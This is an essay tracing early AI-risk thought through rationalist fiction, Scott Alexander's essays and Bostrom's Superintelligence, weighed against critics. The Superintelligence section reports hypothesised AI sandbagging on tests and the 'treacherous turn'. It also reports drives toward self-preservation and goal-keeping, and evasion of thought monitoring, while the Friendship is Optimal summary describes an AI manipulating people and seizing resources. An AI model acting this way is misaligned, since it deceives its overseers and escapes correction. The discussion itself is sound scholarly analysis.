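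A close reading can't show what readers took from the story, and Yudkowsky himself was often wrong about this. Harry's favourite teacher, Professor Quirrell, is secretly Voldemort. Yudkowsky assumed this would be obvious, since it is also true in Rowling's first book, and expected readers to feel dread whenever Quirrell was kind to Harry. Many of them missed it. Some concluded that Quirrell was a time-travelling version of Harry, and Yudkowsky later admitted that he had accidentally included good evidence for this. Readers who didn't recognise the villain could easily have missed an unstated parallel with AI.

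### Aliens and a pony princess

Yudkowsky had written more directly about minds unlike ours a year before HPMOR, in *Three Worlds Collide* (2009). He posted the novella in eight parts from 30 January, at about the same time as *Value Is Fragile*. In the introduction, he says he wrote it to illustrate points about metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. The story is set in a future "where AI never worked", as he puts it in the first lines of the opening part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens*. He calls this outcome impossible.

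A human spaceship meets two alien species. The first, the Babyeaters, are intelligent, cooperative and sincerely moral, and they believe that eating most of their own children is the greatest good. The humans are horrified, but better arguments won't change the Babyeaters' minds, because the Babyeaters want something different and haven't made a mistake in reasoning. The novelist Peter Watts, in *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, enjoyed how hard the crew find it to explain why the practice is wrong.

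Then the Super Happy People arrive, with far better technology. They hate suffering and want to end it for both the Babyeaters' children and humans. They propose to alter all three species so that each gives something up. In one ending, humanity submits. In the other, the crew destroy a star and kill billions of people to cut the route to the rest of humanity. Yudkowsky invited readers to find the second solution and told them that this ending would become the true one only if somebody did.

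The Babyeaters illustrate the claim that an intelligent mind need not share human values. The Super Happies show how a kind and much more powerful species could still take away things that people want to keep. A critic in All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* saw their future more favorably, pointing out that the Super Happies have friends, make new things, explore and enjoy meeting strangers. People usually object to a life of pure pleasure because it would lack all of these. On this reading, Yudkowsky's aliens are too appealing to prove that slightly different values would ruin the future.

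*Friendship is Optimal* (2012), by a writer using the name Iceman, centres on an AI. In the plot described by TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game based on its cartoon *My Little Pony*. Hanna, an AI expert who runs the games studio, builds an AI version of Princess Celestia, the ruler in the cartoon, and gives it the single goal of satisfying everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". The AI must also have people's consent.

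The AI does exactly what Hanna asked. It finds that it can satisfy people's values best if they live permanently inside the game, so it persuades them to let it copy their minds into a computer. It understands psychology so well that it can arrange events until almost anyone says yes. People then live as ponies forever, because the commercial game it was built for was about ponies. Those who refuse watch civilisation collapse as everyone else leaves. Later the AI strips other planets, including some with intelligent life, for resources.

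Each turn in the plot has a counterpart in the AI argument. The machine has a goal that sounds good, and nobody can correct it once it is powerful. It acquires resources because they help with that goal, as Omohundro had predicted almost any advanced AI would. The rule about consent fails even though the machine never breaks it, because a sufficiently good manipulator can always obtain consent. Iceman assumes without argument that one AI would get so far ahead of everybody, which Hanson had disputed, and showing the consequences vividly doesn't make that assumption more likely.

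Readers disagreed about whether the ending was a disaster. TV Tropes records that some people needed to be told that the story was cosmic horror, not wish-fulfilment. On another science-fiction forum, a poster in the discussion *Friendship is Optimal* thought the story's humans were absurdly lucky compared with most people who try to build such a machine, because they survived and got much of what they wanted. Another author, Defoloce, wrote a sequel, *Always Say No*. According to TV Tropes' *Friendship Is Optimal*, the AI in the sequel recruits a former soldier to reach people who are now willing to enter the game but cannot get there alone.

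By then readers had begun to speak of "rationalist fiction" or "rational fiction" as a genre. Its worlds follow consistent rules, its characters pursue their aims intelligently, and its readers should have enough information to solve the mysteries themselves. Fans of HPMOR tried to do so, and *Methods of Rationality predictions* collected their forecasts of its plot so that people could check them later. Some of the stories Fanlore lists are about dangerous minds. In Alexander Wales's *Branches on the Tree of Time* (2013), a time traveller from the *Terminator* films tries to rewrite the goals of Skynet, the computer that starts a nuclear war. In his *The Metropolitan Man* (2014), Lex Luthor has to decide what to do about Superman, an alien who could destroy humanity.

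### Critics and defenders

HPMOR divided readers from early on. The legal scholar William Baude called it the best Harry Potter book ever written, and the science-fiction author David Brin also praised it. Clearer Thinking (2015), a website that teaches reasoning, recommended it to readers who wanted to learn from Harry's methods. But one reader quoted on Fanlore compared it to Ayn Rand's novels, in which characters deliver the author's philosophy and those who hold it win. This reader also complained of "mini-lectures" and singled out the Sorting Hat's reflections on self-awareness. Others resented Yudkowsky for using Rowling's characters to promote his institute when he hadn't read past her third book.

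Chapter 8 gives the critics some support. After the number puzzle, Harry tells Hermione that he and two friends frightened a timid boy, Neville, to make him less afraid of bullies. She says this was cruel. He replies that only the consequences matter. The only objection she can then think of is that Neville might have nightmares, and Harry has an answer for that too. Even sympathetic readers found him hard to bear. In their fan podcast *We Want MoR*, Steven and Brian (2019) called him a "pretentious prick" and wondered whether they were supposed to like him.

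Yudkowsky had warned in his preface that not everything Harry does is "a lesson in wisdom". He also told Gretta that he had avoided giving Harry artificial weaknesses and had strengthened everyone around him instead. Hermione beats Harry in every class except broomstick riding, and Dumbledore, the headmaster, has access to all the prophecies. Quirrell is probably the best defence against the charge that Harry is infallible. Harry is right about psychology experiments, but he trusts Quirrell, his closest adviser, for most of the book, helps him free a murderer from prison, and discovers only near the end that Quirrell killed Hermione. This defence works better on a second reading, though, because so many people failed to recognise who Quirrell was on the first.

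The book can also flatter its readers. Yudkowsky said that many of its characters see themselves as the only sane person at Hogwarts, often with good reason. He wanted each of them to be the hero of their own story, but this also lets readers who follow the reasoning feel that they belong to a small group of people who can think. VICE noted the promise that anyone could improve their life by copying Harry. It compared the book and its workshops, which cost $4,000 for a weekend, to the beginnings of Dianetics, the self-help system that grew into Scientology, though it conceded that the workshops drew on real research and seemed mostly harmless. Some fans had gone further in 2011 and called the story bait for an apocalyptic cult.

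The best-known hostile review, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review* by the pseudonymous blogger su3su2u1, gave the book one and a half stars out of five but praised some clever reworkings of Rowling's world, including Merlin's restriction on spells. Beneath Gretta's interview, a commenter complained that nobody had asked Yudkowsky about the book's weaknesses. Another thought the ending taught a poor lesson, because defeating a much stronger enemy ought to take long preparation. A third replied that an intelligent enemy would have prepared for everything predictable, so only a surprise could beat him.

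Readers still argue about HPMOR. Anthea, in *A Podcast of Very Low Probability*, introduces it as the fan fiction "that created the modern world" and recommends a book of essays on the alt-right as further reading. Wales, who writes in the same genre, has complained that the main plot starts too late. WSCFriedman (2026), in *Harry Potter And The Methods Of Rationality Is A Disney Movie*, accepts that the book has flaws but thinks Wales has misread its structure. A reader who knows from the start who Quirrell is can see the plot under way in the first week of school, while one who doesn't may have to wait for most of the book's 660,000 words.

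## Scott Alexander's blog

Scott Alexander's essays reached people who liked arguing about medicine, politics and statistics, while Yudkowsky's stories reached people who liked fantasy and puzzles. Few of Alexander's early essays had anything to do with AI. He wrote regularly for LessWrong under the name Yvain. According to the EA Forum, he studied philosophy, graduated from medical school in Ireland in 2012 and trained as a psychiatrist in Michigan. In February 2013 he started his own blog, Slate Star Codex.

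During the blog's first year, Alexander wrote about melatonin, bad medical statistics, abortion rates, virtue ethics and how hospitals treat the dying. In October he published a rebuttal of the neoreactionaries, a small online movement that rejected democracy and admired strong rulers.

### How little he wrote about AI before 2015

Alexander later became one of the best-known writers on AI risk, and in 2025 he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of how the technology might develop. But in 2013, AI was clearly not one of his main topics. None of the more than eighty essays from that year mentions AI in its title, though his titles are often cryptic, so some of the essays may touch on the subject.

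In July 2014, while reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Alexander wrote at least two essays centered on very advanced machines. *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland*, published on 13 July, starts from a passage in the book about billions or trillions of digital minds competing for a bare living. Alexander warned at the top that the post ended in "total crackpottery". *Meditations on Moloch* followed on 30 July, and he later replied to some of its critics.

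*The Library of Scott Alexandria* (RobbBB, 2015), a guide for new readers, gives a similar picture. It selects 171 of Alexander's posts, including older ones from LessWrong, and sorts them under thirteen headings, which include medicine, game theory, liberty and social justice, but not AI. RobbBB worked on e-books for MIRI, so a lack of interest in AI is unlikely to explain the missing heading.

*Five Years and One Week of Less Wrong*, Alexander's account of what LessWrong had achieved, also leaves out AI risk. He noted that people who reread the Sequences often found them obvious, yet remembered being amazed the first time. He had been "shocked and excited" by them even though he already had a philosophy degree. He wondered what else the community had learned so thoroughly that nobody remembered not knowing it.

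His list includes:

- why people fail to do what they have decided to do, and how much small inconveniences put them off;
- decision theory, the study of how to choose well;
- the unreliability of much medical research;
- Schelling points, the choices people settle on when they can't communicate;
- polyamory, which 15% of users by then practised or identified with.

He also discussed efficient charity. About 30% of LessWrong users called themselves effective altruists, and he estimated that together they gave more than a million dollars a year. But he didn't think the site had much influence on the founders of the main organisations, who had been interested in charity before they found it.

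The absence of AI from this list suggests that five years of discussion on the site had produced no new idea about AI risk that Alexander, one of its most devoted readers, thought worth listing. It doesn't prove that users had lost interest in the subject, because Alexander was looking for progress made since 2009, and Yudkowsky had published most of his case by then.

In the comments, Yudkowsky estimated that about 15% of the Sequences was original and 60% was standard in at least one academic field. Another commenter had read them a year earlier and decided that Yudkowsky must be the smartest man on the planet, but now thought of LessWrong as a website about basic philosophy and cognitive science.

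### The argument about Moloch

*Meditations on Moloch* takes its title from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, in which Moloch, a god of child sacrifice, represents the cruelty of modern civilisation. Alexander asked why bad arrangements survive when everyone hates them. He argued that competition can leave all the competitors worse off even if they can all see it happening. He called these situations "multipolar traps" and gave fourteen examples, from arms races to cancer.

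One of Alexander's examples is about fish farming. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a long critique on another blog, gives the figures. A thousand people each own a farm on the same lake. In clean water a farm would earn $1,000 a month, but the waste from each farm costs every farm on the lake $1 a month. If they all pollute, each farm loses $1,000 a month and earns nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, so if everyone installs one, everyone earns $700.

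Then one owner, Steve, disconnects his filter. He saves $300 and loses only the $1 that his own waste costs him, so he earns $999 while the others drop to $699. Any owner who disconnects a filter gains $299 and costs the other 999 farms a total of $999. If they all follow their own interests, they end up earning nothing again. A voluntary pact doesn't solve the problem, because each owner earns the most by staying out while everyone else signs.

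Alexander thought that all the traps he described worked in roughly the same way. Someone gets ahead by giving up something that people value, and rivals must give it up too or lose. In the end nobody is ahead, and they have all lost something of value.

He then asked why life isn't already unbearable, and found four reasons:

1. Sometimes there are more resources than the competitors can use up.
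2. Bodies have limits. Starving workers produce little, and nobody can have a baby every month.
3. Companies have to please customers and attract workers, and politicians have to please voters.
4. People can coordinate through laws, customs and institutions.

Alexander argued that technology would weaken all four. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly and use up any surplus. Machines don't need food or sleep. Once robots could do every job better and more cheaply, companies would no longer need people as workers, or as customers, since people would have no wages to spend. Better propaganda would let politicians win votes without governing well. Coordination might last longer, but it would be useless against a superintelligence more powerful than everyone else combined.

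Alexander saw two likely outcomes. One, which he called Yudkowsky's nightmare, was a superintelligence turning everything into paperclips or something equally pointless. The other was Hanson's future of emulated human minds, which Hanson doesn't consider a nightmare. Alexander feared that these minds would compete by editing themselves until they had discarded art, love and perhaps consciousness. This gave readers who had sided with Hanson against Yudkowsky a reason to worry too.

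Some neoreactionaries proposed that a strong ruler should wall off a society from destructive competition. Alexander took this seriously, since a ruler with no rivals would have no need to compete. But he pointed out that the ruler might be another Stalin, and that foreigners would go on competing outside. His own solution was to put a "Gardener" in charge of the entire universe. This would be a superintelligence that shared human values and could stop anyone from restarting the competition.

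Alexander took from Bostrom the idea that a machine able to improve itself might get far enough ahead to suppress all competition permanently. In Yudkowsky's argument, such a sudden leap is a large part of the danger. Alexander also saw it as the way to end harmful competition, and wrote that if several competitors were likely to make the leap at once, "we would be super-doomed". Hanson's view that improvements would spread among many firms therefore challenges Alexander's solution more than his account of the problem.

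Even if one machine did get far ahead, its values might be slightly wrong, and nobody could correct it if it ruled without rivals. Karnofsky had raised much the same objection to the Singularity Institute's plans. One commenter objected that real monarchs are never outside the system, because they need generals and officials to keep them in power. A superintelligence might not need anyone, but then people would have no way left to restrain it.

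Alexander answered that there was no safe alternative. He expected people to create something immensely powerful soon, and thought that competition, left to run its course, would destroy everything they valued anyway. He defended his plan as "at least" one that somebody could act on.

This answer depends on competition being as destructive as Alexander believed, which Nintil disputes. Alexander had imagined a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who refuses or complains. Nintil replies that sooner or later somebody would admit to their family over dinner that the rule was absurd. The family wouldn't kill them, and the agreement would spread to their friends. Real people also deal with one another repeatedly, so they have reasons to cooperate. Rival companies can even stop competing by merging, as PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com did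 in 2000.

These are good objections to Alexander's account of the present, but weaker ones to his forecast. He had already listed coordination as something that protects people now, and he feared future competitors that might not be human. But his forecast seems inevitable largely because of his examples, and if people escape from ordinary traps as often as Nintil suggests, it is less clear that they need to gamble on a Gardener.

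Some people who already worked on these questions admired the essay. A researcher at FHI told LessWrong users to read it at once, and said the institute might study the idea under a more respectable name.

### Taking up the case directly

In May 2015, after the events of 2014 had brought AI risk into the newspapers, Alexander published *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He recalled that when he became interested around 2007, people usually told him to come back once somebody other than "random Internet crackpots" believed it. Karnofsky had noticed the same reaction in 2010. Alexander wrote that after Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates expressed concern, the usual reply was that none of them was an AI expert.

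The writer Ramez Naam had just made that point in an article about what AI researchers thought. *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI* (Polhemus, 2015) reports that Naam consulted Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, and three others in the field. Littman dismissed fears of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" as unrealistic.

Alexander responded with a list of ten living researchers, plus Turing and Good. It included Stuart Russell, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning. The list disproved the claim that no real expert took the subject seriously. It couldn't show how common such views were, because Alexander had included only people who had made strong statements about superintelligence or its risks. Some of them weren't alarmed. The roboticist Hans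 Moravec, for example, expected machines to replace humanity and welcomed it.

Alexander also thought the two sides disagreed less than it seemed. The sceptics often said that human-level AI was far off and that banning AI research would be foolish, and he agreed with both points. Krakovna (2015) recommended his post that same month in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, on the Future of Life Institute's website.

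In a follow-up on Slate Star Codex, Alexander said he was more than 95% confident of his claims about where AI would eventually lead, but only about 50% confident that it made sense to work on the problem at the time. Many commenters accepted the long-term claims but saw no point in worrying yet. They discussed what would have happened if Turing had tried to prevent computer hacking in 1945. He might have advised people to keep their punch cards in a locked box, out of reach of German spies.

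In December 2015 Alexander explained the fast-takeoff argument in *Should AI Be Open?* He asked readers to imagine an AI that is as clever as a cow on 1 January and has begun building a ring around the sun by 1 February.

### Who was reading

Examples like the cow help explain why people outside the rationalist community enjoyed the blog. Alexander was funny, often said how confident he was in a post, and argued politely with people whose politics he disliked. In the February 2018 post *We've Got Five Years, What A Surprise*, he thanked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and journalists including Conor Friedersdorf, Tom Chivers and Ross Douthat for linking to him when he was relatively new. One commenter had found the blog through the columnist Megan McArdle in 2015. Another valued it as a place where communists and anarcho-capitalists could argue civilly.

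Few of these readers seem to have gone on to LessWrong at first. Alexander's surveys there found that only a small number of users had arrived through his blog by 2014. The blog may still have had a wider influence, because people could read about Moloch and the Gardener without visiting the forum. But his first major essay on AI risk appeared in the same month as Bostrom's book and drew heavily on it, so the blog is better evidence of how Bostrom's ideas spread than of what prepared the public for them.

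By 2018 his readers had come to expect posts about AI. The title of his anniversary post referred to a David Bowie song, but one commenter had hoped for a new estimate of how much time was left to solve the AI alignment problem.

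## The argument of Superintelligence and its critics

Alexander was reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) in July 2014, the month it first appeared. Oxford University Press published it in Britain on 3 July and in the United States in September. It has fifteen chapters, some equations and more than forty pages of endnotes. In the preface Bostrom says he wrote it for "an earlier time-slice of myself", and admits that this could be "a narrow demographic".

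*Superintelligence* still became a New York Times bestseller, according to both Khatchadourian's New Yorker profile of Bostrom, *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), and Oxford's description of the paperback (Bostrom, 2016). A place on that list shows that many people bought the book in a particular week, but it doesn't show how many copies sold in total or how many buyers finished it.

In Fitch's interview *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom gave three aims for the book. He wanted to make people take seriously what would happen if AI research succeeded, to break the problem of controlling the resulting machine into smaller problems that researchers could work on, and to give readers a more realistic picture of humanity's future. By the time of the interview, he thought he had achieved the first.

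### From human-level machines to superintelligence

Bostrom begins by observing that the survival of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves, because people are more intelligent. He argues that humanity could come to depend on machines in the same way. People would have the advantage of building the machines, but he thinks they would probably get only one chance to do it safely. He considers it somewhat likely that machines will reach human-level intelligence this century, and says his argument does not require it to happen soon.

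Bostrom describes five ways to create a superintelligence. People could program an AI, copy a human brain onto a computer, improve human brains biologically, connect brains to computers, or make organisations and networks more intelligent. Having several ways makes it more likely that a superintelligence will arrive eventually, but not that it will arrive suddenly. Better diets soon stop making people cleverer, genetically improved children still have to grow up, and organisations work at the speed of their members. Only machines could improve very quickly. Bostrom told Fitch that he expected programmed AI to arrive before copied brains.

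The next step is the "takeoff" from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014), written for an online group that read the book chapter by chapter, lists three kinds: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one.

Bostrom drew on Yudkowsky's argument that the brains of a village idiot and Einstein are nearly identical, though people see a huge gap between them. A machine might therefore take decades to reach the idiot's level and then pass Einstein's within weeks. Bostrom also thought that a machine might reach human level with plenty of resources still unused, which he called an "overhang". If the program needed little computing power, its owners could buy thousands of times more. If it could read with the understanding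 of a ten-year-old but at a computer's speed, it could master the Library of Congress in a few weeks.

### The takeoff formula

Bostrom summarises the process in a formula:

**Rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance**

Optimisation power (*O*) is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance (*R*) is how hard the system is to improve. The formula for the rate at which the system's intelligence (*I*) grows is d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*.

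Suppose a machine starts with an intelligence of 1, about the same as a person's. Human researchers supply a constant effort of 1 and recalcitrance is 10, so the machine gains 0.1 a month. It reaches 2.2 after a year and 7 after five years.

Good's intelligence explosion can be modeled by assuming instead that the machine does the research itself, so that the effort equals its own intelligence. The machine starts improving at the same rate, but each gain makes the next come faster. Its intelligence doubles about every seven months and reaches roughly 400 after five years.

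But improvements may also get harder to find. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, a machine that is twice as clever faces a problem that is twice as hard. The two effects cancel out, and the machine again reaches only 7. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, used a similar example to argue that a self-improving machine need not explode. Between and beyond these cases there are others:

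| Who does the research | How recalcitrance behaves | Intelligence after one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with constant effort | Stays constant | 2.2 | 7 |
| The machine | Stays constant | 3.3 | About 400 |
| The machine | Rises with the square root of intelligence | 2.6 | 16 |
| The machine | Rises in proportion to intelligence | 2.2 | 7 |
| The machine | Rises with the square of intelligence | 1.8 | 3.6 |

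Bostrom did discuss the possibility of rising recalcitrance, although Benthall wrote that he had not. He expected it to rise, for example, once people had made the easiest improvements to a copied brain, and he argued that a takeoff could still be fast if effort grew quickly enough. Both men can be right because, as the table shows, growth still accelerates if recalcitrance rises more slowly than intelligence, but not if the two rise together.

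Bostrom's most dramatic example assumes that recalcitrance falls. At first people do nearly all the work of improving the machine, and its ability doubles every eighteen months, roughly in line with past progress in computing. Eventually the machine contributes as much as people do, a point Bostrom calls the "crossover". If recalcitrance keeps falling in the same way, the next doubling takes seven and a half months, and the machine is a thousand times more capable within 17.9 months of the crossover. At eighteen months the equation gives an infinite answer, though Bostrom points out that physical limits would stop the growth before then.

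The formula clarifies the disagreement but can't settle it, because the answer depends on how recalcitrance behaves, and nobody had measured that for a human-level machine. Benthall noted that Bostrom doesn't even give units for intelligence.

### Doubts about a fast takeoff

Grace broke Bostrom's argument for a fairly fast takeoff into ten steps and found it weak. She especially doubted that a human-level machine would soon do most of the work of improving itself. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, for example, its employees might save only 0.05% of their working time, because they might spend only 0.5% of it searching. That saving would be too small to start an intelligence explosion. To reach the crossover, a project has to produce most of what it needs for its own progress.

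Grace also questioned whether extra effort speeds up progress as much as the formula implies. Government funding for renewable energy rose steeply after the 1979 oil crisis, but the measures of progress she looked at barely changed. This was only one example, and she had not studied it in depth, but it is a useful warning against treating money as a measure of optimisation power.

Participants in the same discussion also questioned the overhang. If reading the internet makes a machine much more capable, its builders would probably have it read the internet long before it reached human level. If more computers were cheap and helped, they would also have bought them already. A machine could then reach human level with no unused resources to produce a sudden jump.

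The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that intelligence might run into a "wall" because hard problems become exponentially more complex. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, quotes Bengio's observation that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. Bengio also said that nobody knew enough to do more than make informed guesses.

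Benthall looked more specifically at prediction, which almost any intelligent task requires. A machine can predict better by calculating more accurately or faster, starting with better assumptions, or getting better data. Nothing can be more accurate than a perfect calculation, and hardware limits speed. A machine cannot intelligently improve its starting assumptions without learning something new, and new data has to come from the outside world. Benthall concluded that a machine rewriting its own software would not be enough to produce an intelligence explosion, and that people should worry more about who has access to data.

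This is a good argument against a machine that becomes superintelligent just by thinking in a sealed room. It is weaker against Bostrom's version, in which the machine also gets more hardware and reads what people have written. A limit on prediction could also be far above human ability. But some limits apply to everyone. Small errors in a weather forecast grow until the forecast is useless, and a much faster computer may extend its useful range by only a few days. A superintelligence could have the same trouble planning far ahead, although to defeat people it would only need to plan better than they do.

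### Could one project get far enough ahead?

A fast takeoff matters to Bostrom mainly because it could leave one project with no serious rivals. He calls this a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. The winner could then form a "singleton", a world order in which a single agency makes the most important decisions. A singleton could be a democracy, a tyranny or an AI.

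Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop. The slower country was about 49 months behind with the atomic bomb and about one month behind in sending a person into space. The longest gap was about 60 months, for missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. A takeoff lasting days would be shorter than any of these gaps, so the leader would probably finish before anyone else began. If takeoff lasted decades, several projects would probably go through it together, because the gaps between them would be much shorter than the takeoff itself.

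In a moderate takeoff, one project could finish well ahead of its rivals, or several might go through the takeoff at the same time. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, and its nearest rival is six months behind. The leader finishes when the rival is still three months short of the crossover. Bostrom compares them to two cyclists climbing a hill, with the gap between them widening when the leader reaches the top and starts down the other side.

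He also gives reasons why the leader might not stay ahead. Rivals can copy ideas, and governments can tax a company, break it up or seize it. But an AI would have an advantage over a human organisation, because its parts need not have private interests and no disgruntled employee could sell its secrets.

Hanson was still unconvinced after reading the book. In a passage that Brundage quotes, he describes intelligence as a name for being good at many mental tasks by having many good mental parts, so "there's no one place to improve it". If he is right, a single AI is much less likely to take over, and much of Bostrom's case for sudden catastrophe fails. That would still leave the crowded world of competing digital minds that alarmed Alexander, which Bostrom discusses in a separate chapter.

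Having the power to dominate the world also doesn't mean wanting to. Quillette's *'Superintelligence,' Ten Years On* points out that the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons in 1945 and did not conquer everyone else. Bostrom agrees that a superintelligence might not use such power, and turns next to what it might want.

### Goals and the means to reach them

The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's claim that a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, almost every point on the graph is a possible mind. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A philosopher might refuse to call a machine rational if it cared only about paperclips, but the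 machine could still be extremely good at making them.

Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long if it could modify itself.

The orthogonality thesis implies only that a superintelligence could have terrible goals. Bostrom argues that this might really happen because simple goals are easier to program. Counting the digits of pi that a machine has calculated is much easier than measuring human flourishing, so a programmer in a hurry to get an AI working might choose a simple, meaningless goal. This claim is weaker than the orthogonality thesis because it depends on how people build AI and what they want from it.

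Even a harmless-sounding goal could be dangerous because of instrumental convergence. This is the claim that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same things as means. Bostrom discusses five:

- **Self-preservation:** an agent can usually do more for its goal if it continues to exist.
- **Keeping its goals:** a future version with different goals would work towards something else.
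- **Greater intelligence:** better reasoning usually leads to better decisions.
- **Better technology:** it gets more out of the same materials.
- **More resources:** matter and energy are useful for almost any project.

He says that none of these is universal. An agent might change its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. People who decide to have a child often expect to come to value that child for its own sake. Someone with a reliable adviser has less need to know things. Nineteenth-century handloom weavers had good reasons to oppose more efficient looms that would destroy their livelihoods.

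The drive for unlimited resources also depends on circumstances. It is strongest in a superintelligence with very advanced technology and no rivals, because it could get more with little effort. Even if its goals concerned only one planet, it could use material from elsewhere to build defences or better computers. An AI with powerful competitors might have good reasons to stop acquiring more.

Bostrom puts these steps together in a chapter called "Is the default outcome doom?" If one AI has a decisive advantage, its goals determine the future. Unless someone has taken special care, those goals may have nothing to do with human welfare. Whatever its goals, the AI will probably try to acquire resources. People need resources too, and their bodies are made of material the AI could use. He concludes that humanity could easily become extinct, but acknowledges that the reasoning still has "loose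 ends". One is whether a project could give its AI better goals or prevent it from gaining a decisive advantage.

### Why tests and instructions might fail

Bostrom argued that keeping an AI in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaved well would not be a reliable safeguard. An AI with bad goals would also have a reason to behave well if it understood that this was how to get out. It might fail some tests on purpose to seem less capable. It would act on its real goals only when it was too strong to stop. Bostrom called this change in behavior the "treacherous turn".

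Bostrom imagines decades in which driverless cars have fewer accidents and military robots kill fewer civilians as they become more intelligent. People would reasonably conclude that greater intelligence makes machines safer. They would have good data for this, but all of it would come from machines too weak to benefit from deceiving them.

This argument makes the danger very hard to test from the outside, because a safe AI and a patient, dangerous one would both be expected to behave well. Critics can fairly complain that no amount of good behaviour would count against the argument. Looking inside the machine might help, but Bostrom thought a sufficiently intelligent AI could realise people were monitoring its thoughts and change them. The argument also depends on the AI having lasting goals that conflict with its makers' goals, since a machine without such goals would have no reason to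 wait.

The other obvious safeguard is to give the AI good goals, but good goals are hard to describe. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, whom Brundage quotes, suggested that an AI with orders to keep people safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". Setting a modest target might not help. Bostrom argues that an AI with the goal of making a million paperclips could never be certain it had succeeded, so it might keep using up resources to reduce a tiny remaining doubt. A sensible person would stop once further checking wasn't worth the effort, but the AI would do so only if its goals gave it some reason to care about the resources it was using.

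Some critics think that a truly superintelligent machine would not be so foolish. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who doesn't believe such a system would fail to care about human values. Bostrom's answer, as he told Fitch, is that "empathy" can mean either understanding what others feel or caring about it. Psychopaths often understand people very well and use this to manipulate them. An AI could likewise know exactly what its makers meant and still pursue the goal they had actually given it.

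Bostrom considers two broad kinds of solution. People could restrict what the AI is able to do, for example by confining it or shutting it down if it exceeds a set limit, or they could shape its goals. One proposal for shaping its goals is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which would have the AI work out what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. This avoids having to list every human value, but somebody must still decide whose wishes count and what to do when they conflict.

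### What was new in the book

Readers of LessWrong already knew most of these ideas. The intelligence explosion came from Good, the drives towards self-preservation and acquiring resources from Omohundro, and the fragility of human values from Yudkowsky. Bostrom also quotes Yudkowsky to warn against imagining machines as human. Yudkowsky's example is old magazine covers that showed giant insects carrying off women in torn dresses, as if an insect would find women attractive.

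In his acknowledgements, Bostrom thanks Yudkowsky, Hanson, Russell, Musk, and Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind. Some of the people who later made the subject respectable had therefore discussed it with him before the book came out. They did not necessarily agree with him, since the list also includes sceptics.

Bostrom mostly organized existing ideas. Khatchadourian wrote that the book was not meant to be deeply original, and that it brought the discipline of analytic philosophy to "a messy corpus of ideas". Bostrom dropped the word "singularity" because people used it to mean too many things. He distinguished between kinds of superintelligence, speeds of takeoff, methods of controlling an AI, and ways each method could fail, and he named most of them. This let researchers who disagreed with him say which step of his argument they rejected.

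Brundage found the book clearer, more rigorous and more complete than earlier writing on the subject, which was mostly in conference papers, wide-ranging collections and journalism. He thought Bostrom had thoroughly refuted the view that people could safely ignore superintelligence for now. He did not think the book had settled whether one AI would suddenly take over.

Bostrom also wrote with unusual caution. The preface warns that many of the book's points are "probably wrong", and an endnote adds that he doesn't know which ones. Critics sometimes missed this because the disasters were so vivid. But a long series of tentative claims can leave readers more convinced than they should be. If five independent steps each had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 17%. The steps in Bostrom's argument aren't fully independent, and a 17% chance of extinction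 would still be alarming, but the outcome isn't necessarily likely just because each step is plausible.

### Intelligence, power and policy

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay posted on a forum for effective altruists, argues that the book's biggest problem is how briefly it discusses what intelligence is. Bostrom's working definition, skill at planning and prediction, is enough for the orthogonality thesis but less helpful for the takeoff formula, which treats intelligence as a single quantity that can double repeatedly. If intelligence is really a collection of separate abilities, a machine might improve enormously at some and hardly at all at others.

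The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power, according to *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group. The programmer Maciej Ceglowski made the same point in his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, observing that Stephen Hawking, for all his brilliance, could not have forced an unwilling cat into a carrier.

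One reply is that Hawking could have asked somebody else to do it. Bostrom argues that an AI could begin with only a screen and a human accomplice. The objection still has some force, because persuading people, building things and running experiments all take time and can go wrong for reasons no one could have worked out in advance.

The chapters on what to do disappointed Brundage most. Bostrom recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Brundage found this hard to disagree with, but he wanted to know which technologies Bostrom meant and how anyone could control their pace. Bostrom also wanted AI projects to cooperate, but he did not explain how to persuade competing companies to do so. The book was more useful for finding a research topic than for making government policy.

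### The dispute over dates

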